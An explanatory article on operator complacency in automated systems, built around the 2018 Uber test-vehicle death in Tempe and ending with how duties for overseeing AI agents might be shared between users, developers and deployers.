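# Shared responsibility for preventing operator complacency in human-machine teams

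## What operator complacency is and what causes it

Operator complacency is the habit of checking an automated system less often than the situation calls for, so that the person in charge of it misses a failure or catches it late. It occurs wherever people watch machines do work once done by hand, including on flight decks, in chemical plant control rooms, in test cars such as the Uber vehicle that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, and more recently at the desks of people who approve the actions of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own). The lapse usually does no harm because the machine usually works. An operator who has stopped looking may get the same results for months as one who looks every minute, and the difference shows only when the machine fails.

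In this kind of work, which engineers call supervisory control, the person monitors a machine and intervenes when necessary instead of doing the task directly. It is now common in military planning, and *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, by Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, lists ten problems it raises for forces that depend on networks of automated systems.

The operator watches the machine and must step in when needed. Designers and leaders have a large effect on how well the operator can do this. Designers decide what the machine does, what it shows, and which tasks stay with the human. Leaders of the organisation that uses the machine set staffing, shifts, targets, training and discipline. When people blame an accident on complacency, they nearly always mean the operator's. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what complacency is and what causes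 it.

### Definitions

The older definition of complacency comes from NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects confidential reports from pilots and air traffic controllers about things that nearly went wrong. The system defines complacency as self-satisfaction that may result in "non-vigilance based on an ...", and *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, a review of complacency research, repeats this definition (Gawron, 2019). Because the definition places the fault in a state of mind, an investigator has to establish that the pilot felt satisfied, that the feeling lowered his attention, and that his belief about the aircraft was unjustified at the time. Wreckage and flight recorders provide little evidence for any of these.

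Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of the experimental work, offered a definition that needs no access to anyone's feelings. It has three features:

1. A person is monitoring an automated system.
2. The person monitors it less often than some standard, or less often than would be optimal.
3. Performance visibly suffers, typically because the person misses a failure or reacts to it late.

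The second feature is the most important. It excludes operators who look as often as they should and miss a failure through bad luck. The third feature gives researchers something to measure, but it is less useful to a safety manager, who wants to find the operators who have stopped looking before anything goes wrong.

Automation bias is closely related to complacency. It occurs with machines that give advice or warnings, and it covers two kinds of error. For example, a pharmacist might use a program that flags dangerous drug combinations. If she withholds a safe prescription because the program wrongly flagged it, she makes an error of commission by following bad advice. If she hands over a harmful combination because the program didn't flag it, she makes an error of omission. Errors of omission resemble complacency because in both cases a person takes the lack of a warning as proof that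 nothing is wrong. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that automation bias and complacency overlap and that attention is central to both. They also found that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias.

### The monitoring experiments

Before 1993, people argued about complacency mostly from accident reports. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) supplied the first experimental evidence that complacency affects performance. In the study, 40 people completed four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation on a desktop computer. They did a tracking task and a fuel-management task by hand while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which the participants were supposed to catch.

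The experimenters varied the reliability of the routine, meaning the percentage of malfunctions that it detected. Reliability stayed constant at either 88% or 56% for some participants and switched between those two levels every ten minutes for others. Participants whose automation had constant reliability detected 33% of its failures, compared with 82% for those whose automation had changing reliability. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes under automation.

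Average reliability was about 70% in both arrangements, so the quality of the machine does not explain the gap. The routine missed about 30 of every 100 malfunctions. Of those 30, the human missed roughly 20 when reliability was constant, assuming similar detection at both reliability levels, and roughly five when it changed.

The constant group also included people whose automation detected only 56% of malfunctions, which doesn't fit the common view that operators become too trusting because a machine is excellent. The automation's consistency seems to have mattered more than its quality. One plausible explanation is that operators have a continuing reason to watch a machine whose behaviour keeps changing, but soon lose interest in one that behaves the same way throughout, whether it performs well or badly.

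In the other part of the study, monitoring was the participants' only task. They detected almost all the failures, and the reliability of the automation made no difference. This shows that the failures were easy enough to see. It also counts against laziness as the explanation for missed failures, because lazy people should do badly when given a single dull job. The vigilance decrement, the fall in detection of rare signals the longer a person watches, cannot explain the missed failures by itself either.

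Participants in the 1993 study met failures repeatedly, which real operators generally do not. Molloy and Parasuraman came closer to working conditions in a 1996 experiment where the automation failed only once. About half of the participants who had several tasks to perform missed the failure. This result may be more worrying for someone who runs a control room, because the first failure there may also be a serious one.

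The best explanation for these results is that operators move their attention to where it seems to be needed. If they neglect the tracking task, the marker drifts off its target within seconds, and if they neglect the fuel task, a tank runs low. When they check the automated task, they usually find nothing wrong. An operator handling all three will therefore drift towards the two manual tasks, which is sensible from moment to moment. Parasuraman and Manzey's review supports this explanation because it shows that complacency appears when operators have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention.

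Evidence from real flights supports this. Gawron describes Jones and Endsley's analysis of 143 incidents that pilots and controllers reported to NASA between 1986 and 1992. Failure to monitor was the largest single problem, and the most frequent reason for it was distraction by another task. Over-reliance on automation was a separate, less frequent reason. Gawron's example of task distraction is the Eastern Air Lines jet that crashed near Miami in December 1972. Its crew were busy with a landing-gear light and did not notice that the aircraft was slowly descending.

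Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman had built a 20-item questionnaire to measure a person's potential for complacency, with questions about things like trust in cash machines. Gawron reports that Prinzel and colleagues gave it to 40 students in 2001 and then set them tasks much like those of the 1993 study. Students who scored above the median were worse both at catching failures of the automation and at the manual tracking task. If they had simply moved their attention from the automated task to the manual ones, their tracking should have been better. The questionnaire scores also correlated strongly (0.71) with a measure of everyday absent-mindedness, and fairly strongly (0.60) with proneness to boredom. Some people therefore seem to be less attentive in general, including when they supervise machines. But the sample was small, and differences between individuals cannot explain why nearly everyone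 does well when monitoring is the only job, so screening out absent-minded people would not solve the larger problem of poor monitoring by operators who have other tasks.

Experience does not appear to cure complacency. Parasuraman and Manzey found it in experts as well as novices, and found that more practice at the same task does not overcome it. This is probably because checking a reliable machine almost always turns out to be unnecessary in ordinary practice. Experts also keep using automation that is failing. In an experiment by Riley, which Gawron summarises, people could hand a simple classification task over to an automated aid. When pilots took part, a third of them kept using the aid the whole time it was failing. This is closer to automation bias than to complacency, but it suggests that professionals are not immune to relying too much on automation.

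Operators do not necessarily like being idle. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift to keep operators from switching the process to manual.

### The loss of skill

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) has shaped most later thinking on the subject. Strauch (2017), in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*, places it in the aftermath of the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident. Investigators had found operator errors among the causes, and managers, designers and regulators were calling for human operators to be removed to eliminate human error. Bainbridge argued that an automated system still needs an operator, who is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate and loses the practice those tasks require.

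Bainbridge argued that operators who only monitor an industrial process can lose the skill to control it manually. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, while an inexperienced one repeatedly overshoots and corrects. Physical skills fade without use, and the sense of how much to adjust and when is among the first things to suffer. An experienced operator who has only monitored for a long time may therefore control the process like an inexperienced one. If she takes over, she may set the process swinging and then have trouble telling whether the original fault or her own corrections are causing the swings. Fixing her corrections also adds to her workload when something has already gone wrong and the process needs unusual handling. Bainbridge concluded that the person who takes over should be more skilled and less busy than average. Automation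 tends to make that person less skilled and busier.

Knowledge also decays when people rarely use it, and they learn how a process behaves only by using that knowledge and seeing the results. Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of operators who had once run the same processes by hand, and that later generations would lack those skills.

Third, the operator lacks a current picture of the process. Bainbridge observed that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who has to take over from automation in a hurry can't do this, and must act on very little information until there is time to check and think.

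Automatic controllers are hard for people to monitor. Designers install a controller because it does the job better than a person, then ask a person to check its work. If the computer weighs more factors than a human can, and does so faster, the operator cannot follow its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. It is unclear how reliable that judgement is when human judgement was too weak for the job in the first place. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, add that monitoring requires skill, because an unskilled monitor would not know what to look for. Strauch cites an early experiment by Wickens and Kessel in which people controlling a system by hand detected its failures better than people watching automation control it.

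Lost skill and complacency are separate problems, and they make each other worse. An operator who has lost skill may catch a failure at once and still be unable to recover, while a complacent operator with excellent manual skills may notice the failure too late to use them. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

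### Is complacency a scientific concept?

Some researchers dispute that "complacency" explains anything. In *Human factors and folk models*, Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) used it as their main example of a folk model, an everyday notion that researchers have adopted without making it testable. They argued, first, that the word substitutes one label for another, whereas an explanation should break a large notion into smaller, measurable parts. For example, investigators might say that a crew missed a warning because it was complacent, then cite the missed warning as proof of complacency. Second, the notion cannot be falsified, because an operator who misses a failure counts as complacent and one who catches it does not, so no observation could show the idea to be wrong. Third, people apply such notions to situations they were not devised for. Dekker and Hollnagel proposed that researchers put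 less weight on inferred states of mind and study the characteristics of performance instead.

Dekker and Hollnagel's criticism seems right about the NASA definition, because self-satisfaction is something investigators infer from the crash afterwards. The criticism is weaker against the experiments, though it still partly applies. The 1993 study by Parasuraman and colleagues tested the claim that steady automation lowers detection in busy people, and the results supported it. The results would have counted against the claim if constant reliability had made no difference, or if the effect had persisted when monitoring was the only task. But Parasuraman and colleagues reported how many failures participants detected, and inferred from the missed failures that participants looked too seldom. Dekker and Hollnagel object to that inference.

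Moray and Inagaki wrote in 2000 that calling behaviour complacent means blaming the operator for failing to detect signals. The aviation consultancy Aerossurance quotes the passage in *Complacency*. They argued that nobody can fairly assign this blame without first saying how often the operator should have looked. A person with several instruments to watch cannot look at all of them all the time, so even a perfect strategy leaves gaps in which a failure can occur unnoticed.

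A simple model shows what such a standard might look like. Suppose that failures arrive at random at a rate of λ per hour, that each hour of undetected failure costs D, and that each look costs c, because it takes attention from other work. An operator who looks once every T hours pays c/T per hour for looking. A failure waits on average T/2 hours for the next look, so failures cost λDT/2 per hour. The total is smallest when

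T = √(2c / λD).

If checking the machine once is as bad as leaving a failure undetected for one minute, the best interval between checks is one hour for a machine that fails once in 30 hours, and ten hours for one that fails once in 3,000 hours. On this model, an operator should check a more reliable machine less often, and she is complacent only if she waits longer than the best interval. Even an operator who keeps to that interval will find failures half an interval late on average. If failures do their damage in seconds, she will find nearly all of them too late to prevent it, through no fault of her own.

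The best monitoring strategy depends on the costs involved. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* describes a more detailed model of a flight simulation in which one of several tasks is automated. In that model, the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was, so high reliability did not justify monitoring less. When the model was applied to data from earlier experiments, it showed that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored in a more costly way than others, which is consistent with complacency. But their monitoring also became more efficient over time, when growing complacency should have made it less efficient, so the poor detection in those experiments may have had another cause.

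Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied to the critics in 2008 by pointing to a large body of experiments on situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is happening around them), mental workload and trust in automation. They argued that researchers can measure all three through behaviour, physiological signals and people's own reports, and can support the measurements with computational models. They also held that the three are distinct from performance and that claims about them are falsifiable. This is a good answer for those three concepts. For example, an experimenter can ask an operator how much she trusts a machine before anything has failed, then see whether her answer predicts what she does. But complacency is not one of the three, and it is harder to defend in the same way because Parasuraman and Manzey's definition includes a visible loss of performance.

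The two camps are closer than the tone of their exchange suggests. Dekker and Hollnagel do not deny that operators miss failures of reliable machines, and twenty years later they restated Bainbridge's ironies with approval. They object to the word "complacency" because it seems to explain the miss, and using it blames one person. The word can be defined in a testable way, but only if someone measures where the operator looked and compares it with a rate of checking fixed beforehand. Few workplaces have such a rate. Telling operators to stay alert does not supply one, and they can rarely work it out alone, because it depends on how often the machine fails, how fast a failure does harm, and how much other work they have. Designers know most about the first two, and leaders decide the third.

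## A worked case: the 2018 Uber test-vehicle death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated Volvo SUV that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road away from any crosswalk. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat. Her job was to watch the road and the automated driving system, and to take over in an emergency. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents without assigning legal fault.

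The NTSB determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her personal phone distracted her throughout the trip. It found that Uber contributed by assessing risks inadequately, overseeing its operators ineffectively and lacking adequate measures against complacency, failures it attributed to a poor safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing as contributing causes.

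In the Tempe crash, unlike in most accidents, a cabin camera recorded where the operator was looking. The driving system also logged its own behaviour to a tenth of a second. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, the division running the tests, designed the driving system and employed the people who supervised it, so one organisation had both the designer's and the leader's duties.

### What the operator did

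The SUV was moving on public roads for 31.5 minutes before the crash. Vasquez spent 34% of that time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where the NTSB concluded she had put her phone. In the nearly three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds. The last glance began about six seconds before impact and lasted five. She started to steer 0.02 seconds before the SUV hit Herzberg and braked 0.7 seconds afterwards. Her longest look away had lasted 26.5 seconds and had passed without incident on the same stretch of road during the previous lap.

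Records from a streaming service show that Vasquez's account was playing a television show from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m., and the crash happened at 9:58. She told investigators that she had been attending to the tablet on which operators logged events, but the tablet's data showed no interaction at that time. Her lawyers later gave a different explanation, in which she was also looking away from the road. They said she was looking at a company messaging program on a work phone on her knee while the show played on her personal phone on the passenger seat (Newsday, 2023).

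The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding. The SUV came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, about 243 feet from the crash site, and the NTSB calculated that full braking within 1.9 seconds of that point would have stopped it in time. That limit looks cautious. At the braking force police measured on that road, a car travelling at 44 mph stops in about 70 feet, so the operator could have waited roughly 2.7 seconds before braking. Although some drivers might still have reacted too slowly to a person in dark clothes at night, streetlights lit the road and nothing blocked the view.

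Vasquez had completed at least three weeks of training, in a programme that included practice with motorised dummies standing in for jaywalkers. She had driven the route in autonomous mode more than 70 times, had never received a reprimand, and had earned a performance reward for the last quarter of 2017. The NTSB found no evidence of fatigue. Earlier in the same trip, she took control three seconds after the driving system sounded an alert that it was disengaging, so she could evidently do the job when prompted. That alert may also have reinforced a belief that the car would alert her whenever she needed to take over, though Uber had not designed it to do so in an emergency.

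### What the designers did

The driving system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the SUV was about 350 feet away. It did not brake for her because of how it predicted movement. The system sorted each object into a category (vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other") and estimated the object's path from its category and past positions. Whenever the category changed, the system discarded the past positions and started again.

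The system classified Herzberg first as a vehicle, then as "other", then alternated between the two. It later classified her as a bicycle, then as "other", then as a bicycle again. After each change, it treated her as a new object, either standing still or travelling along the lane beside the SUV. It never classified her as a pedestrian. A correct classification would have helped only if it had lasted long enough for the system to track her movement, because the designers had not included crossing mid-block among the goals it could assign to pedestrians.

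Uber had reason to expect jaywalkers. Its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, its operators routinely encountered jaywalkers, and the company trained operators to watch for them.

At 1.2 seconds before impact, the system placed Herzberg in the SUV's path and calculated that avoiding her would take harder braking than its limits allowed. This triggered a one-second pause that Uber called action suppression. The system held off braking while it checked whether the hazard was real, or until the operator took over. Uber wanted to prevent violent braking for false alarms, a reasonable concern with unfinished software. But the system didn't alert the operator when the pause began. If a crash was still unavoidable when the pause ended, the system sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually instead of braking hard to lessen the impact. In Tempe, the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact,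 too late for anyone to react.

Removing the pause would probably not have prevented the collision by itself. Uber's limits allowed braking to increase by 5 m/s² each second, up to a maximum of 7 m/s². Reaching that maximum would have taken 1.4 seconds, and only 1.2 seconds remained. There was a better opportunity to prevent the collision during the roughly four seconds earlier when the system was tracking Herzberg without predicting where she was going.

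The Volvo also had factory-fitted collision warning and emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. Both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. According to Uber and Volvo, the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and might interfere with each other, and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. After the crash, Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement with its own systems active. Emergency braking prevented the collision in 17 of them, partly because slowing the car gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it cut the impact speed to below 10 mph.

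Volvo's simulation assumed ideal sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. The SUV was travelling at about 43 to 44 mph, and the upper limit for the system's pedestrian function was 43 mph. However, Thatcham Research, a British centre, reconstructed the crash on a closed course with the same model and a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the NTSB reported that the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. Leaving the Volvo system on would very probably have made the crash less severe, and might have prevented it.

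### What the leaders did

When Vasquez began training in 2017, each test car carried two people. One watched the road from the driver's seat while the other used a laptop to record anything unusual. In September and October 2017 Uber gave both jobs to the driver. The company told the NTSB that a new tablet had made recording simpler, and that the change let it run more cars. The driver now had to look away from the road occasionally to use the tablet, and no longer had a colleague who might spot a hazard or notice her using a phone.

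The switch to solo operators came while Uber was pushing for more mileage. In Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022), employees recalled leaders telling operators to "crush miles", and by late 2017 Uber was boasting of 84,000 miles a week. Some employees heard that the company wanted to spread its labour costs over more miles. Uber denies that cost played a part. Jonathan Barentine, who trained the operators, told Wired that a company would normally use a solo operator only with more mature software, and that the change made his colleagues on the training team uneasy.

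Some operators found it harder to leave their phones alone once they worked without a partner. On his first day alone, Adam Caplinger, an operator in Pittsburgh, took a photograph at a red light and reported himself. Managers then showed him video of himself typing on the phone after the car had started moving, which he did not remember doing. Uber fired him. He and another operator fired for taking a photograph told Wired that they would not have done it with a second person in the car. They had an obvious motive to spread the blame, but Caplinger's failure to remember typing suggests that operators may not know how much they look away.

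Uber could check on its operators because every test car had a camera facing them. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it reviewed video and caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule. It retrained nine and fired nine. The NTSB found that these reviews were infrequent and usually followed a report of a possible violation, so nobody knows how common phone use was. Finding 18 cases in so few checks was a good reason to check more often, but Uber apparently did not. Investigators found no sign that anyone had examined Vasquez's videos before the crash. If her behaviour that night was typical, almost any earlier recording would have shown it.

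Tempe had 16 supervisors for 254 operators. The division had over 1,000 employees but no safety department or formal safety plan. Its head of operations was also its safety manager, despite having no experience in safety management, so the person responsible for running the tests was also in charge of judging their risks. The phone rule was in a general policy booklet, and operators did not sign for it individually.

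Leaders also received a direct warning five days before the crash, when Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving truck operation, emailed executives and lawyers urging them to put a second operator back in each car and reduce the fleet. Fortune (2018) quoted his complaint that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage", usually because of poor behaviour by the operator or the technology. By contrast, Uber's records list 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode over about 18 months, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car. Miller may also have been counting minor damage or damage during manual driving. His proposed remedy was specific, and Uber adopted the main part of it only after Herzberg's death.

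### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash, and Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test a week later. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it drove only a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at up to 25 mph, with two people in each car. A new camera monitored the person in the driver's seat. If that person looked away from the road for several seconds, the system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor, who reviewed the video. A chime three seconds into Vasquez's last look down would have left her about three seconds, perhaps enough to brake.

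Uber limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, with a mandatory break after two. Its earlier policy had allowed ten hours of driving. The new limit is sensible, but long driving hours played no evident part in Tempe, where Vasquez had been driving for about 45 minutes. The company also created a safety department independent of the development and testing teams, and introduced "concern reporting", which let any employee raise a problem and ask for testing to stop. It began building a safety management system, an organisation-wide procedure for controlling risk, which it expected to take four to five years.

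The table sets the main opportunities that each party missed beside Uber's later remedies.

| Party | Missed opportunity | Later remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Watching the road closely enough to see Herzberg in time to brake | Second person watches too; chime sounds after several seconds of looking away |
| Designers | Predicting Herzberg's path while the system tracked her | System keeps past positions when the category changes, and allows for mid-block crossing |
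| Designers | Braking or alerting the operator when a crash became likely | No pause before braking; hard braking even if it can only soften the impact |
| Designers | Keeping Volvo's emergency braking active | Volvo's braking stays on; Uber's radars use a different frequency |
| Leaders | Keeping two people in the car | Two people in every test car |
| Leaders | Reviewing cabin video regularly | Automatic reports of inattention go to a supervisor |
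| Leaders | Giving someone outside operations charge of risk | Independent safety department |
| Leaders | Acting on Miller's warning | Any employee can ask for testing to stop |

Uber expanded its operator training, but most of the remedies changed the car, the crew or the organisation and did not depend on operators trying harder. Several were available before the crash. Uber and Volvo solved the radar conflict within nine months, and Uber had already run two-person crews.

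It is less clear how well the changes worked. Uber ran a simulation in which software it had revised after the crash braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided Herzberg. But the company was testing the software on the same case that had exposed the faults. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the pause, but only at speeds up to 25 mph. The NTSB gave no figures for how often operators looked away before and after the new camera was introduced, and concluded only that the second person and the camera "begin to address" the failures of oversight.

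Arizona changed much less. It had not required companies to apply to test with a person in the car, and it still did not when the NTSB reported in November 2019. The NTSB recommended that the state require developers to submit a plan for managing operator inattention before testing.

### Criminal liability and the dispute over cause

In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber as a corporation. The law firm Jones Day (2019) noted that the prosecutor's office did not explain its decision. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith cautioned that the decision did not exonerate the company (WAMC, *Uber Not Criminally Liable In Death Of Woman Hit By Self-Driving Car*, 2019). Uber had settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter soon after the crash.

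Vasquez was the only person charged over the death. A grand jury indicted her in 2020 for negligent homicide, which carried four to eight years in prison. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Newsday reported that her lawyer told the court Uber should share the blame because it had sent her out without a second employee. The prosecutor replied that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", which was to keep her eyes on the road.

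In *Death By Uber 4*, an analysis of the crash, Green agrees with almost everything in the NTSB report except its choice of probable cause. The report explains that people are very poor at monitoring reliable automation and calls Vasquez's distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". Green argues that, if so, the cause lies in the circumstances that produced the distraction, and that Uber had far more time and knowledge to change them than Vasquez did. (He also thinks Herzberg was better placed than Vasquez to prevent the crash.) He suspects that the NTSB was following an old convention in which the probable cause is the event closest to the accident and anything earlier is a contributing factor. Under that convention, the operator will usually be the cause, because the person supervising a machine is the last one able to act.

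Green is right that the NTSB's evidence does not single out the operator. The NTSB found that Vasquez would probably have avoided or softened the crash had she been attentive. Volvo's simulation supports much the same conclusion about the designers, who would probably have avoided or softened it had they left the emergency braking on. Wired quotes Robert Sumwalt, then the NTSB's chairman, describing the collision as "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by Uber.

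But complacency only partly explains Vasquez's behaviour. People in the 1993 experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues did well when monitoring was their only job, and Vasquez had little else to do. If she was watching the show, she had added a competing task herself, against a rule she knew. Green objects that nobody could watch the same road with full attention for 73 circuits. That is probably true, but to avoid this crash she only needed to look up often enough to notice a person crossing a lit road. However, the people in the experiment worked for two hours, while Vasquez had done the job for months. Uber had also already caught 18 operators using their phones and could have predicted that another would.

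*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an Arizona State Law Journal article, raises the question of whether anyone in Vasquez's position could reasonably be expected to respond instantly. Nobody could have responded to the alert in time, but someone watching the road would have had a few seconds to react, and Uber's procedures required her to watch it. She could therefore have met that duty that night, even though Uber had made it unlikely that all its operators would always do so.

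Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice-chairman, used the word "complacency" for both the company and Vasquez. He wrote in his concurring statement that Uber had removed the second person because everything was going so well. On this view, the managers made the same mistake as the operator by relaxing their checks after a long run without a serious accident. Miller's email suggests that they had less reason to relax than they thought.

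## Dividing the duties among operators, designers and leaders

An organisation has to decide, before any accident, who will do each of the things that keep an operator watching. These may not be the same people whom investigators and courts would hold at fault afterwards. If Uber had hired a safety manager the week after the Tempe crash, she would have carried no blame for it, but she would have had a duty from her first day to prevent another. Vasquez, the operator in the crash, pleaded guilty, but by then she could do nothing about Uber's cars.

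Duties also differ from blame in that one party's duty to prevent an accident does not reduce another's. When a jury divides fault in percentages, the shares must total 100, so every point it assigns to a driver comes off the manufacturer's share. But an operator can have a full duty to watch the road while the designer has a full duty to make the car brake. Saying that Uber should have kept two people in the car therefore does not lessen Vasquez's duty, even though it often sounds like an excuse for her.

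### A test for assigning duties

It is only worth assigning a duty to someone who can carry it out. That takes five things:

1. Information: she can tell when she needs to act.
2. Time: she has long enough to act before the harm occurs, and other work does not fill it.
3. Skill: she knows what to do and can do it.
4. Authority: she may act without asking, and her colleagues and managers will accept it.
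5. Motive: she has a reason to do it on an ordinary day, when nothing seems wrong.

If one of these is missing, the organisation can supply it or give the duty to someone else. Writing the duty into a job description without supplying what is missing only determines who will be blamed if something goes wrong.

In Tempe, Vasquez's duty to watch the road on that trip meets most of the criteria. Her motive was probably the weakest part, since looking away had never had bad consequences for her. No operator could have fulfilled a duty to keep the whole group of operators from drifting into bad habits, because operators could neither review one another's video nor put a second person back in the car. Uber's leaders had the cameras and the authority to do both, but they seem to have lacked motive, because they wanted the cars to log more test miles.

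Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, arrive at a similar list by asking when a person who oversees an AI system actually reduces risk. They hold that she does so if and only if she has:

- causal power, meaning that she can really change what the system does or what follows from it;
- epistemic access, meaning that she knows enough about the situation to choose the right action;
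- self-control, meaning that she can decide on an action and follow it through, which includes keeping her attention on the job;
- fitting intentions, meaning that she wants to reduce the risk.

On their account, a person is morally responsible if she has causal power, epistemic access and self-control, and an effective overseer is a morally responsible person who also has good intentions. It follows that if a company gives someone an oversight job that nobody could do, for lack of knowledge or control, it cannot hold her morally responsible for failing. The account also allows several parties to be responsible for the same risk, such as the overseer and the organisation that deploys the system.

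The two lists mostly agree. Information corresponds to epistemic access, and motive to fitting intentions. Sterz and colleagues leave competence out of their definition because it works through the other conditions, and they treat time pressure as reducing knowledge and, in extreme cases, causal power. Listing skill and time separately is less elegant but more useful to managers, who can provide training and time more directly than epistemic access.

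Authority is a little more than causal power. Sterz and colleagues exclude "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work, but they count an unattractive option as a real one. An operator whose manager will dock her pay for stopping the line therefore has causal power, but she lacks the kind of authority that would help when the line needs to be stopped.

Self-control is the condition that matters most for complacency, but the five-part test does not list it separately. Sterz and colleagues describe a person overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person's mind would wander, and conclude that the oversight would become ineffective. Skill in the test should therefore mean what an ordinary trained person can keep up for a whole shift. A duty to watch a quiet screen for eight hours demands more than that, however willing the operator is.

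Neither list says how much of each condition is enough. Sterz and colleagues leave that question open, and it probably has no general answer.

### Responsibility without authority

David Woods, a researcher in human factors, described a common problem he called the responsibility-authority double bind, in which a person remains responsible for an outcome that a machine, or the organisation around it, effectively controls. Suppose a program gathers the data and makes a diagnosis, which a doctor must then accept or reject. She is allowed to overrule it, but she would have to redo the whole diagnosis to know whether she should, and nobody has given her the time. If she accepts bad advice or rejects good advice, she is still responsible for the error.

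The anthropologist Madeleine Elish described how the human operator tends to take the blame after a failure, even with little control over it, which protects the technology and the company behind it. She called this a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Her cases included the Three Mile Island accident and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009.

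The outcome of the Tempe case fits Elish's argument, since Vasquez was the only person to face charges, but the facts fit it less well. Blaming Vasquez for failing to respond to the car's last-moment alert would be a clear example of what Elish had in mind, but she did control where she looked before it sounded. Elish's argument is a good reason to ask what the operator could have done at each moment, but it does not show that operators are always powerless.

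Taking away an operator's authority may also weaken her sense that the outcome depends on her. In an experiment described in *Don't blame me* (2026), people oversaw a drone that crashed. Those who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash, than those who did. The experiment measured how people felt about the crash, not how closely they watched. Still, a lack of authority could easily reduce an operator's motivation to check, because she has little reason to do so if she believes that her decisions change nothing.

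### Who carries the burden of overseeing AI agents

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing AI agents should be a joint effort, but that the burden currently falls almost entirely on users. Users get instructions in guidelines and on-screen messages to review claims and double-check for mistakes, but the products contain almost nothing to help them do it.

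The user of an agent has an unusually hard operator's job. She wants the agent to finish her task, but she must also judge whether each step is safe, foresee its consequences and grant permission. The agent produces plans, reasoning and records of its actions faster than she can read them. After many routine requests she develops approval fatigue, meaning she keeps approving them without paying close attention. Mitchell and colleagues add that long use of AI may erode the skills needed for oversight, the same irony that Bainbridge described.

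They divide responsibility for the remedy between developers, who should build supports into the product, and deployers (the organisations that use it), who should change how people work with it. Their inventory has six categories.

| Category | Examples | Who mainly acts |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic friction | User records her own view before seeing the agent's; agent waits for explicit verification before a consequential step | Developer |
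| Decision design | Limits on what the agent may do without approval; related actions arrive together for review | Developer |
| Behavioural monitoring | Tracking whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same; planting known errors | Developer builds it, deployer acts on it |
| Training and exercises | Regular practice without the AI; training in judging its output | Deployer |
| Workload and scheduling | Enforced breaks; rotation between tasks | Deployer |
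| Role design | Reviewers who gain nothing from approval; no output targets that discourage scrutiny | Deployer |

The inventory is a set of proposals drawn from earlier research, some of it on quite different machines, and nobody has tested the full set on AI agents. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring the overseers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that a company could reuse the data to judge performance. Monitoring is also subject to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. For example, a reviewer who knows that her employer times her reviews can leave the window open while she does something else.

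Mitchell and colleagues also answer three objections. One is that the harm to users' thinking is modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent acts, and the user has to follow a many-step plan as it runs. They also cite users' reports of flagging attention and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. The comparison with search engines seems weak for the reason they give. Their evidence of damage to thinking is weaker than that argument, since someone writing an essay is not supervising anything. Parasuraman and Manzey's finding that practice does not cure complacency is a better answer to the hope that people will adapt.

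Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with another objection, that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, and several of their proposals are tools of this kind. But an explanation helps only an operator who reads it carefully, and it can make her trust the system too much. No interface can shorten her shift or give her expertise she lacks, so someone who controls staffing has to do that.

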